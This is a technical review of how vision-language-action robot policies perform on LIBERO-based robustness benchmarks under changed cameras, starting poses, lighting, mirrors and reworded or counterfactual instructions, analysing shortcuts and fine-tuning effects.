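- Starting pose: they gave the arm's joints random offsets before the task began.
- Lighting: they varied the light's colour and direction, the highlights on objects, and the shadows.
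- Background: they put new textures on the walls and the table.
- Sensor noise: they added blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass to the images.
- Layout: they added unfamiliar objects or moved the target object.
- Language: they reworded the instruction.

The table gives success rates in percent for three of the models and for a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout | Language |
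|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 61.0 |

Averaged over all ten models, success fell by 62 percentage points with a changed camera and by 60 with a changed starting pose. It fell by 40 points with sensor noise, about 30 each with changed lighting and layout, 25 with reworded instructions and 23 with new backgrounds. The relatively small drop from rewording is weak evidence that the models can handle varied wording, because some of them hardly use the instruction.

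These averages depend on how large Fei and colleagues made each change. Although they call the changes modest, they moved some cameras around the scene by tens of degrees. A change in camera angle and a change in lamp colour also can't be measured on a common scale. *RoboSeed* (2026), which ran another model on the same benchmark, therefore cautions against drawing causal conclusions from differences between the categories.

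A camera change should be harder for a policy to handle than a lighting change. A bowl under a dim lamp looks darker but appears at the same place in the image, so a policy that has learned which image positions call for which movements can still reach it. If the camera moves, the bowl appears somewhere else in the image although it hasn't moved on the table, and the learned movement is wrong.

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes w²VLA, a model that receives a map of where the target object is in each image. For the LIBERO tests, the map came directly from the simulator, so the policy always had the object's correct position in the image. Its success rate still fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera changed, while lighting and background changes each lowered it by less than two percentage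 points. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that the policy had learned a link between map positions and gripper movements that holds only for the training camera. With a different camera, the policy can therefore reach for the wrong place on the table even though the map is correct.

A changed starting pose causes trouble for another reason, which is that it can put the arm in a position that no demonstrator visited. Compounding errors can do this too, but only after the arm has started moving. $\pi_0$ failed more than nine times out of ten when it started from a changed pose.

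### Clutter, moved targets and a blacked-out camera

The layout category combines two changes, adding unfamiliar objects and moving the target, so Fei and colleagues also tested each one separately. For five of the ten models, including $\pi_0$, adding objects reduced success only slightly, but moving the target reduced it a lot. The researchers conclude that these models can focus on the target among distractions, but have learned where it usually is rather than what it is.

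The clutter result is weak evidence that a policy attends to the target, though, because a policy that always reaches for the same spot will also ignore a new object beside it. Clutter did cause some failures. In one, the arm hit an added object on its way, and in another, the policy mistook a nearby object for the plate.

Moving the target is a harder test, but the success rate doesn't show whether the policy failed to find the object or found it but couldn't produce a movement to its new position.

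To find out why several models lost only about ten points under changed lighting, Fei and colleagues also replaced the external camera's image with a black frame and left the wrist camera on. Three of these models still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their tasks. With both cameras black, success was close to zero. Much of the robustness to lighting therefore comes from the wrist camera, which sees objects from close up and gives the policy a more stable view of their shape. Models with only an external camera did far worse under changed lighting. OpenVLA lost 72 points, Nora lost 57 and WorldVLA lost 50.

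The wrist camera also seems to help with camera changes. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. However, Fei and colleagues changed only the external camera, so the models with a wrist camera still had one view unchanged from training. In the blackout test, a robot that could see only what was in front of its gripper could do so well partly because the objects in LIBERO are nearly always in the same places.

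### Two changes at once

A new kitchen usually differs from the old one in several ways. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, using 2,000 trials for each pair, to find out whether the effects of the individual changes are additive.

Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. If the changes act independently, each one preserves a fixed share of the successes, and the shares multiply:

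$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}}=\frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}}\cdot\frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

The measure that Fei and colleagues use, the compositionality gap, is a covariance. They imagine running all four conditions equally often and looking only at the successful trials. The gap is the share of these trials that had both changes, minus the share that would have had both if the changes were independent. In terms of the success rates, this works out as

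$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that the pair does more damage than the separate effects predict.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of trials in the unchanged scenes, 85.8% with a new background and 57.3% with a changed camera. If the two changes had independent effects, it would succeed about 51% of the time with both. The measured rate was 37.7%, about 13 points lower. The corresponding $\Delta$ of about −0.016 looks tiny only because $\Delta$ compares shares of the successful trials. The new background lowered the success rate by about 11 points on its own, but by about 20 points once the camera had moved.

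All 15 pairs did worse than independence predicts, and the gap was statistically significant for 12 of them. The three exceptions all involve lighting. Fei and colleagues attribute the gaps to entangled representations, meaning that the network doesn't keep the different factors separate. A simpler explanation could also be that the errors add up. If a grasp tolerates an error of 2 centimetres and each change shifts the gripper by 1.5 centimetres in the same direction, either change alone is harmless, but both together make the gripper miss. Whatever the cause, tests of one change at a time overestimate how well a policy will do where several things differ.

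### Moved and missing objects in LIBERO-PRO

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are almost copies of its training tasks. So they tested OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ after changing the objects' appearance, the objects' positions, the instruction, the task or the surroundings.

Moving objects was among the most damaging changes. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ failed every time once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and $\pi_{0.5}$ failed every time beyond roughly 0.4. If the units are metres, as in LIBERO's scene files, 0.2 units is 20 centimetres, four times the width of the square in which a bowl starts in the original benchmark. On the Goal suite with changed positions, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 38% of trials, and OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ succeeded in none.

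Zhou and colleagues also observed that when they moved an object, the gripper tended to go to where the object had stood during training. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), which reuses these position tests, attributes such errors to an instruction shortcut, in which the policy goes to the named object's old place.

In another test, Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing but still instructed the arm to put it in the basket. The arm reached for the dressing's usual spot and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup.

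Changing an object's colour, texture or size lowers a policy's score less than changing its position. Zhou and colleagues don't count this smaller drop as robustness, because a policy that replays a memorised movement will work just as well when a bottle changes colour. They conclude that high LIBERO scores mostly reflect rote memorisation.

That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. An arm that goes to an object's old place has not used the object's current position properly, but it may still use the images for other things, such as correcting the last few centimetres of a grasp. If the models were only replaying recorded movements, they would also have done much better with both cameras blacked out. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, describes the same behaviour but states that this behaviour alone does not establish memorisation as the cause.

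### Disturbed movements

All the tests so far changed what the policy sees or where things start. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also interfered with the commands the policy sent to the arm. It ran LIBERO with 17 perturbations: five to the commands, six to the images, three to the surroundings and three to the instruction.

Without any perturbation, $\pi_0$ succeeded 96.0% of the time. The table shows its results, with averages worked out from the individual rates.

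| What Guo and colleagues disturbed | Average success of $\pi_0$ | Least harmful | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 44.5% | Uniform noise, 63.5% | Constant offset, 23.0% |
| Images | 62.6% | Motion blur, 93.7% | Dead pixels, 20.8% |
| Surroundings | 74.8% | Lighting, 94.3% | External force, 37.1% |
| Instruction | 80.9% | Changed sentence structure, 84.7% | Changed words, 78.7% |

The success rate was 93.1% with irrelevant objects in the scene, the third change to the surroundings. The external force acts on the arm's movement, as the disturbed commands do, so it fits better with them than with lighting and clutter.

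Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile part of the system. They also compared disturbances of equal relative size. Action noise equal to 2.5% of the full command range cut the success rate of $\pi_0$ to 52.4%, and at 5% the policy failed completely, while images had to be much noisier before success collapsed. They attribute this to errors compounding in imitation learning.

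That is probably part of it, but equal percentages are not equally severe. If commands range from −2 to +2 centimetres per step, 2.5% of the range is one millimetre. A constant error of that size adds up to 10 centimetres after 100 steps unless the policy corrects it, whereas small errors in pixel brightness don't accumulate. Disturbed commands would also make the task harder for a person steering the arm. We would need to know how well a person or a conventional controller copes with the same disturbance to tell how much of the failure comes from the policy and how much from the difficulty of the task.

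Two of the 17 policies tested in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* coped with one disturbance of this type, a lasting change to the way the robot executes commands. X-VLA succeeded 71.7% of the time and LingBot-VA 86.7%, while the other 15 policies succeeded at most 5% of the time.

The choice of perturbations also affects which model looks best. Guo and colleagues found $\pi_0$ more robust by 5.1 points than $\pi_0$-FAST, a variant that generates discrete action tokens. On Fei and colleagues' benchmark, $\pi_0$-FAST did better, scoring 61.6% overall against 53.6% for $\pi_0$. This is mainly because $\pi_0$-FAST performs much better when the camera is moved, a change that is not among Guo and colleagues' 17 perturbations.

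### Mirrors

A mirror makes a real object appear somewhere it isn't. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the RoboDojo-Mirror benchmark around this problem. They tested five systems on eight simulated tasks, first without a mirror and then with one upright mirror, two upright mirrors or a mirrored tabletop. The systems include WALL-OSS, a VLA; VPP2 and Awomo-0.5, two world action models, which predict future images as well as actions; and GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that controlled the robot through software tools.

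Without mirrors, the five systems succeeded between 60.8% and 72.5% of the time. Every kind of mirror lowered every system's success rate. The average drop ranged from 10.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra to 56.7 for the policy Rex-M1 Preview, whose success rate fell to 4.2% on the mirrored tabletop.

The confusion was clearest in three of the tasks, which VPP2 completed in 97.8% of trials on the ordinary table and 4.4% on the mirrored one. In 95.6% of the mirrored trials, its gripper closed and lifted without the target inside it, which never happened on the ordinary table. In another task, VPP2 had to push a T-shaped block away from an upright mirror. In one arrangement, where the block and its reflection formed a single outline, VPP2 hit the mirror about 12 times per trial and moved the block less than a hundredth of a millimetre.

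An upright mirror is also an obstacle and an unfamiliar object, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests for WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with non-reflective panels of the same size in the same places. They report that both policies failed more often with the mirrors than with the panels. They also report that in at least half of the cases where a policy failed only with the mirror, the robot had not touched the mirror or the panel.

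Their counts also show how much of the drop in success came from the plain panels. WALL-OSS succeeded in 81 of 120 trials without a mirror and in 26 with one mirror. In nine pairs of trials it failed only with the mirror, and in four only with the panel, so it must have succeeded in 31 trials with the panel. The plain panel alone therefore accounts for 50 of the 55 lost successes. With two mirrors, plain panels account for 40 of the 63 lost successes. For Awomo-0.5, they account for 45 of 54 with one mirror and 26 of 65 with two.

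So the test with one upright mirror mostly shows that a large new object beside the workspace disrupts these policies. Reflections matter more with two mirrors, and probably also on the mirrored tabletop, which adds no new object. The tabletop test has no control with an unfamiliar but unmirrored surface, but a new surface alone seems unlikely to make VPP2 close its gripper on nothing in nearly every trial. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop on a real arm, where $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 77.5% to 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop.

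### What newer models have gained

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus than the ten that Fei and colleagues first tested. In a comparison in Tsagkas and colleagues' paper, which uses figures from *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026), $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeds 96.9% of the time in unchanged scenes and 96.1% under changed lighting. New backgrounds lower its success rate by less than two percentage points. Over all seven kinds of change, it averages 84.6%, compared with 53.6% for $\pi_0$.

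Other newer models have different strengths. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a world action model that is hardly affected by changed starting poses. *Leap-VLA* (2026) presents a model that performs fairly well with a moved camera but badly with changed lighting, almost the opposite of $\pi_0$. Cosmos Policy is another world action model, and ABot-M0 is the model tested in *RoboSeed*. All figures below are success rates in percent on the final version of LIBERO-Plus, which has 10,030 test scenes. The rates for $\pi_0$ therefore differ slightly from those in the first table.

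| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 72.0 | 76.6 | 96.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 73.4 | 63.3 | 98.9 |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 |
| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 |
| Leap-VLA | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 |

So none of these weaknesses is common to all VLAs. *Leap-VLA* says that its policy relies on geometry and motion to find objects, but has trouble with lighting because it overfitted to the colours and brightness of its training images.

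Some of the newer models still struggle with changed layouts. ΔWAM succeeds in only 58.4% of these layouts. *StellaVLA* (2026) describes a model that receives an example demonstration along with its instruction. The demonstration raised success by 23.5 points under camera changes but by only 0.1 points under layout changes, because it shows objects in a different arrangement.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* is a harder test for the same generation of models, with 22 changes present from the start and 20 that happen during the task, such as an object moving while the arm is reaching for it. Each of the 17 policies lost an average of at least 25 points with the first kind of change and at least 16 with the second. MolmoAct2, for example, fell from 97.2% to 71.2% with the first kind and 76.9% with the second.

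A change during the task can be harder or easier for a policy than the same change beforehand. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of trials when the place where it had to put the object changed before the task began, but in only 29.2% when that place changed during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded in only 6.3% of trials when the camera moved beforehand but in 60.8% when it moved partway through, perhaps because the policy had already done part of the task by then.

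### Is the problem only narrow fine-tuning?

Nearly all of the policies in the LIBERO tests had been fine-tuned on a few fixed scenes, with one camera position and one kind of lighting. A policy can fit that data without learning to cope with a moved camera. Critics can therefore object that these experiments measure the effects of narrow fine-tuning and are weak evidence about VLAs in general.

There is good evidence for this objection. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 additional training trajectories by replaying the original LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes and keeping the successful replays. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on this data raised its success with changed cameras from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with changed starting poses, which the new data did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The policy thus improved most where the training data had become more varied.

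Other groups got similar results. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that training on LIBERO-Plus data raised its model's success rate with changed cameras from 58.1% to 95.4%. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained with only the standard camera succeeded in 16.8% of tests with changed cameras. Training on images from other viewpoints raised this to 74.7% but lowered success with the standard camera from 91.1% to 78.7%. Another training method reached 87.2% with changed cameras without that drop.

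Fine-tuning can also reduce the range of real-world settings in which a capable model works well. *SimVLA* (2026) reports how $\pi_{0.5}$, which had coped with unfamiliar homes, performed after fine-tuning on 200 real demonstrations per task from one place. It made 67.8% of the possible progress on tasks in the familiar mock kitchen, but only 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home.

The objection is therefore largely right about the cause, but the results still matter because adapting a model to a new robot or task usually requires fine-tuning, and developers usually collect the data in one place. More demonstrations help, but the gains shrink. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on a real arm with 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations of one task, its success rate under disturbances was 37.5%, 60.0% and 65.0%, respectively.

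Pretraining also matters. $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ were both fine-tuned on LIBERO, yet their results with a changed camera differ by almost 60 points. If narrow fine-tuning were the only cause of failure, the two should have failed about equally often.

Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, tested $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-FAST and GR00T N1.5 in a realistic simulator. The models had learned from large real-robot datasets and were not trained on simulated data. Most of the 15 perturbations tested were still very difficult for them. To check whether the simulator itself caused problems for policies trained on real images, Sedlacek and colleagues compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials, covering seven tasks and five of the perturbations. They found that progress in the simulator closely tracked progress on the real robot.

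The LIBERO results do not show how often a robot will fail in a home or factory, because researchers did not choose the changes to match their frequency there. Fei and colleagues also removed scenes that most of their baseline models could solve, so a LIBERO-Plus score is not a success rate for typical changes. Users of the benchmark normally run each altered scene only once, so they cannot tell whether a policy that failed would always fail in that scene or was unlucky.

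Most of these experiments also keep the requested task the same, so a policy can often succeed without using the instruction, even when the lighting or background changes.

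## Simulation experiments that change the instruction

A policy that puts the bowl on the stove when asked may have used the word "stove", or it may do the same in that scene whatever the request. To find out, researchers keep the scene as it was and change the words. They do this in three ways:

- They remove the instruction. Any success that remains must come from the images and the robot's own joint angles.
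- They give a counterfactual instruction, which is a feasible request for a different task in a familiar scene. The scene now suggests one task and the words another, so the robot's behaviour shows which has more influence.
- They reword the same request. The task hasn't changed, so a drop in success comes from the wording.

### Removing the instruction

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three models on LIBERO with the normal instructions and then with none. The table gives success rates in percent.

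| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Normal | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| $\pi_0$ | Normal | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| $\pi_0$ | None | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Normal | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | None | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

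On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT performs as well without an instruction as with one, because the image is enough to identify which item the demonstrators picked up in that scene.

The ten Goal tasks start from the same scene, so without an instruction a policy has no information about which one to perform. Even if it completes one of them perfectly in every trial, that task will match the requested one only 10% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ score almost exactly 10%, so they may still be completing tasks competently, but without the information needed to select the right one.

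$\pi_0$ does much worse than the other two when the instruction is empty. It may rely on the instruction more, or the empty instruction may disrupt its behavior because training never included one. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, avoided this ambiguity by giving the policy a fluent instruction that was familiar from training but belonged to another task in the same suite, while still scoring the original task.

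A policy can ignore the instruction on one suite and respond to it on another. Given the wrong instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed the original task in 96.4% of trials on the Object suite, but it scored zero on the Goal suite, as did $\pi_{0.5}$ and the original OpenVLA. Two of these three models score 10% with no instruction at all, so the wrong instruction must have steered them away from the original task.

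Fei and colleagues also tested blank instructions and, like the others, found that OpenVLA-OFT's performance barely changed on the Object suite. But they report a significant drop only on the Long suite, which they attribute to long tasks needing more guidance. That is hard to reconcile with the other results. OpenVLA-OFT kept 85.0% on Long in Fang, Feng and colleagues' test and 87.0% with Li and colleagues' wrong instructions, and no policy could keep a high score on Goal without instructions.

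### Requesting a different task

Success without an instruction shows that the scene is enough to trigger a task, but not what happens when a user asks for something else. To test this, Fei and colleagues changed the target in the Object suite, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, and changed the success condition to match. Success fell to nearly zero. In one trial they describe, the arm fetched the alphabet soup although the instruction named the butter. In another, it fetched the butter instead of the tomato sauce.

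Fang, Feng and colleagues built a whole benchmark on this idea, called LIBERO-CF. It keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but assigns 50 new tasks in four suites:

- CF-Spatial has 15 tasks whose targets were only background objects during fine-tuning.
- CF-Object has 10 tasks that ask for a different item.
- CF-Long has 10 tasks with several steps and new targets.
- CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that did not appear in fine-tuning. The letters stand for "out of distribution".

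Each model gets 50 trials per task. The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, even if the model doesn't complete the task. Fang, Feng and colleagues compute this rate and the success rate for both the requested task ("faithful") and the task the model learned to associate with the scene during training ("biased").

Each cell of the table shows the percentage for the requested task, followed by the percentage for the training task. X-VLA is a smaller model with 0.9 billion parameters.

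| Model | CF-Spatial success | CF-Object success | CF-Long success | CF-OOD success | Average success | Average grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1 / 80.7 | 0.0 / 97.6 | 0.2 / 54.4 | 0.1 / 81.7 | 0.4 / 78.6 | 4.7 / 83.6 |
| $\pi_0$ | 34.4 / 19.1 | 0.0 / 45.0 | 1.1 / 63.1 | 2.7 / 52.9 | 9.6 / 45.0 | 28.8 / 63.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 24.4 / 56.9 | 5.8 / 66.8 | 15.8 / 50.4 | 6.9 / 69.6 | 13.2 / 60.9 | 30.8 / 65.6 |
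| X-VLA | 3.2 / 58.9 | 0.0 / 50.2 | 47.6 / 9.1 | 4.4 / 38.8 | 13.8 / 39.3 | 37.3 / 56.1 |

On average, $\pi_{0.5}$ completes the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the old training task in 60.9%. On CF-Object, OpenVLA-OFT completes the old training task in 97.6% of trials, about as often as when users ask for it.

A low score for the requested task would be weak evidence on its own. Fine-tuning included no demonstrations of these tasks in these scenes, so a policy might understand the request but lack the movement. In that case, though, the arm should reach for the right object and fumble. Instead, it usually completes a different task from start to finish, which is direct evidence of a scene shortcut. (Fang, Feng and colleagues call it a vision shortcut.)

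Lack of skill explains some failures. On CF-Spatial, $\pi_0$ touched the named object in 70.9% of trials but completed the task in only 34.4%. Contrary to the general pattern in the table, $\pi_0$ on CF-Spatial and X-VLA on CF-Long completed the requested task more often than the old one.

The three models evaluated on both tests rank in the same order on each. OpenVLA-OFT keeps the most success without an instruction and returns to the old task most often, followed on both measures by $\pi_{0.5}$ and then $\pi_0$. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect matching rankings if both tests measure the same tendency.

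#### Where the gripper goes

Fang, Feng and colleagues also mapped where $\pi_{0.5}$ closed its gripper across 50 trials on pick-and-place tasks from CF-Spatial. With the training instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the training object. With a counterfactual instruction, they spread over both the named object and the training object. With no instruction, they still centred mainly on the training object. The instruction therefore influences where $\pi_{0.5}$ grasps, but often less than the scene does.

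If the training object attracts the gripper, removing it should help the models follow the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues took the training objects out of the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same counterfactual instructions. The three models' average grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and their average success rate rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. Success rose from 24.4% to 54.4% for $\pi_{0.5}$, from 34.4% to 51.1% for $\pi_0$, and from 1.1% to 14.4% for OpenVLA-OFT.

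In many of the original trials, then, the policy was capable of the movement but went to the wrong object. However, the improvement overstates how well the policies follow the instruction, because with one object fewer on the table, even a policy that grasps whatever is left will reach the named object more often. Running the reduced scenes with an empty instruction would show how much of the gain comes from having fewer objects to choose from.

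### Counterfactual Action Guidance

Because the words have some influence, Fang, Feng and colleagues tried to amplify it. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, adapts a technique called classifier-free guidance, which makes image generators follow their prompts more closely. The policy computes an action chunk with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and a second one from the images alone, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. The difference between the two estimates what the words contribute, and the method multiplies it by a factor $\omega$:

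$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

With $\omega=0$ the robot ignores the instruction, and with $\omega=1$ it behaves as usual. Values above 1 push the movement further in the direction the instruction shifted it.

Suppose the stove is on the right, the plate is on the left, and the gripper always went to the stove in training. Given only the images, the policy would move the gripper 2 centimetres to the right. When it is also told to use the plate, it moves the gripper 0.5 centimetres to the right. The instruction has shifted the movement 1.5 centimetres to the left, but the gripper is still heading for the stove. With $\omega=1.5$, the result is $2-1.5\times1.5=-0.25$, or 0.25 centimetres to the left. With $\omega=3$, it is $2-3\times1.5=-2.5$, or 2.5 centimetres to the left.

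Fang, Feng and colleagues tested two versions. The training-free version gets the second chunk by giving the same model an empty instruction. The other gets it from a separate model trained without language input. They set $\omega$ to 1.5 for most models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the images. The table shows average success rates on LIBERO-CF in percent, again with the requested task first and the training task second.

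| Model | No guidance | Training-free version | Separately trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 / 78.6 | 0.9 / 76.3 | 2.1 / 41.0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 9.6 / 45.0 | 9.6 / 27.6 | 10.4 / 25.8 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.2 / 60.9 | 16.8 / 43.5 | 21.7 / 36.2 |
| X-VLA | 13.8 / 39.3 | 19.5 / 42.6 | 17.1 / 31.1 |

The separately trained version raised the grounding rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 30.8% to 46.3%. However, guidance stops the robot from doing the old task more often than it gets the robot to do the requested one. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the separately trained version cut completions of the old task by 24.7 points but raised completions of the requested task by only 8.5 points. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures are 37.6 and 1.7 points.

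The formula explains some of these limits. If the words make no difference to the predicted movement, guidance has nothing to amplify. If $\omega$ is too large, the arm moves less accurately, as Fang, Feng and colleagues observed. The guided movement also differs from both predictions, so it may hit an obstacle that both would have avoided. Guidance also cannot give the policy a skill it lacks.

The extra computation raises the time per chunk from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the separately trained version roughly doubles memory use. Image generators usually learn to work without a prompt by training with the prompt randomly removed. When Fang, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ this way and used it for both predictions, success on CF-Spatial fell to 3.7%, compared with 24.4% for the unguided policy. They explain that removing words during training further weakened the policy's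 use of language.

### Rewording the same request

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task the same and changes only the wording of the instruction, whereas a counterfactual instruction changes the task itself. It uses 4,092 new versions of the ten Goal instructions, varying the object's name and the phrasing of the action separately. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cooktop", "I need the stove turned on", or the hint "the stove is still off". None of the new versions appeared in fine-tuning.

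All seven model configurations did worse, by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 fell the least, from 98.8% to 76.0%, and VLA-Adapter fell the most, from 98.2% to 46.3%. $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 97.6% to 71.4%, and OpenVLA-OFT from 97.9% to 64.7%.

Renaming objects lowered success the most. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 90.0% of trials when the object kept its name and in 41.7% when it had a new one. Across the seven configurations, this gap ranged from 19.8 to 51.0 percentage points. Indirect phrasing also lowered the average success rate across the models, from 82.7% with the original wording of the action to about 48% with questions and hints.

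Kim, Kim and colleagues then compared the gripper's path in each failed trial with the average path of successful trials, allowing for differences in speed. They counted a path as different if it was further from that average than the path of any successful trial. By this measure, 79.5% to 95.5% of failures followed a different path. The researchers conclude that the policies mostly misidentify the task rather than fail while attempting the right one. This is plausible, although the measure doesn't distinguish between an arm carrying out another task and one moving aimlessly.

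Changing the name of one object in an instruction can make a policy fail almost every time. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that $\pi_{0.5}$ turned on the stove every time with "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". Turning on the stove is one of ten tasks in the Goal scene, which also contains an ordinary plate, so the policy may have taken "hot plate" to mean that plate. Watts and Cui used a language model to work out which phrasings succeed and to rewrite each instruction before the policy received it. This raised success on familiar LIBERO tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% without changing the policy.

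Recent models still have this weakness to varying degrees. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports scores between 51.2% and 82.2% on LIBERO-Para for a newer group of models. The small model in *CoBoVLA* (2026) loses only 10.3 points, but from a lower starting score of 91.4%.

### How can a policy work without an instruction but fail when it is reworded?

OpenVLA-OFT still averages 69% success with no instruction, but rewording the instruction lowers its success rate by 33 points. Fei and colleagues, who found a drop of only 15.6 points when they reworded instructions for the same model, concluded that VLAs largely ignore language. Kim, Kim and colleagues concluded that VLAs match familiar keywords. These conclusions conflict, because changing the keywords shouldn't affect a policy that ignores the words.

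The difference in suites explains much of the contradiction. The 69% comes almost entirely from the Spatial, Object and Long suites, while LIBERO-Para uses only the Goal suite, where the same model scores 10% without an instruction.

Li and colleagues measured both effects on the same models and suites. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when it was given another task's instruction and when the correct instruction was reworded. A minus sign means a gain.

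| Model | Change | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Another task's instruction | 22.4 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Rewording | 1.0 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 3.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Another task's instruction | 26.4 | 66.0 | 97.2 | 37.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Rewording | 1.2 | −1.0 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| OpenVLA | Another task's instruction | 83.2 | 86.4 | 76.0 | 55.0 |
| OpenVLA | Rewording | 38.0 | 15.6 | 36.8 | 19.0 |

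Rewording the instruction clearly hurts OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ only on the Goal suite, where the words are indispensable. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT loses only 1.6 points with a completely wrong instruction, so a correct but reworded one can hardly do more harm. It is robust to rewording there because it doesn't need the words. By contrast, $\pi_{0.5}$ loses 66 points on the same suite with a wrong instruction and nothing with a reworded one, so it uses the words and copes with new wording.

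#### Differences between the tests

The choice of suites also helps explain why Fei and colleagues found a smaller effect. Only 410 of the 1,537 language tests in the final version of LIBERO-Plus belong to the Goal suite. A loss of 33 points on Goal and none on the other three suites would average about 8 points if all four were weighted equally. The overall loss of 15.6 points they found is therefore compatible with a severe loss on Goal.

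Fei and colleagues thought keyword matching was unlikely, because success hardly fell even when they replaced the keywords with everyday descriptions, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. But they pooled this result over four suites, so it can't rule out keyword matching on the one suite where the keywords matter.

The loss also depends on the type of rewording. Li and colleagues' rewordings, which keep the names of the objects, lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score on Goal by 10.4 points, about a third of the loss on LIBERO-Para. In Kim, Kim and colleagues' results, OpenVLA-OFT scored only about 8 points below normal when the object kept its name. The two studies' results are therefore similar for that kind of rewording, and most of the additional loss on LIBERO-Para comes from renaming the objects.

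Differences of this size make "robustness to language" hard to express as one number. The models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* average 84.3% on the language tests of LIBERO-Plus and 70.9% on LIBERO-Para. The gap ranges from 8.9 to 18.6 points across models.

One author judged that 78 of the 240 rewordings in Li and colleagues' study changed the task slightly, although a language model had approved them. Without those 78, every estimated loss stayed within its original margin of error.

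#### Why the original OpenVLA behaves differently

The original OpenVLA needs the correct instruction on every suite. Its success rate falls to 2.4% or less when it is given another task's instruction, even on suites where the image alone shows which task to do. So a policy doesn't necessarily learn to ignore the instruction when the image is enough to identify the task. OpenVLA-OFT, which learned from the same demonstrations with the same underlying network, mostly doesn't need the instruction outside the Goal suite. Unlike the original, it also has a wrist camera, joint angles as input and a different action head, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

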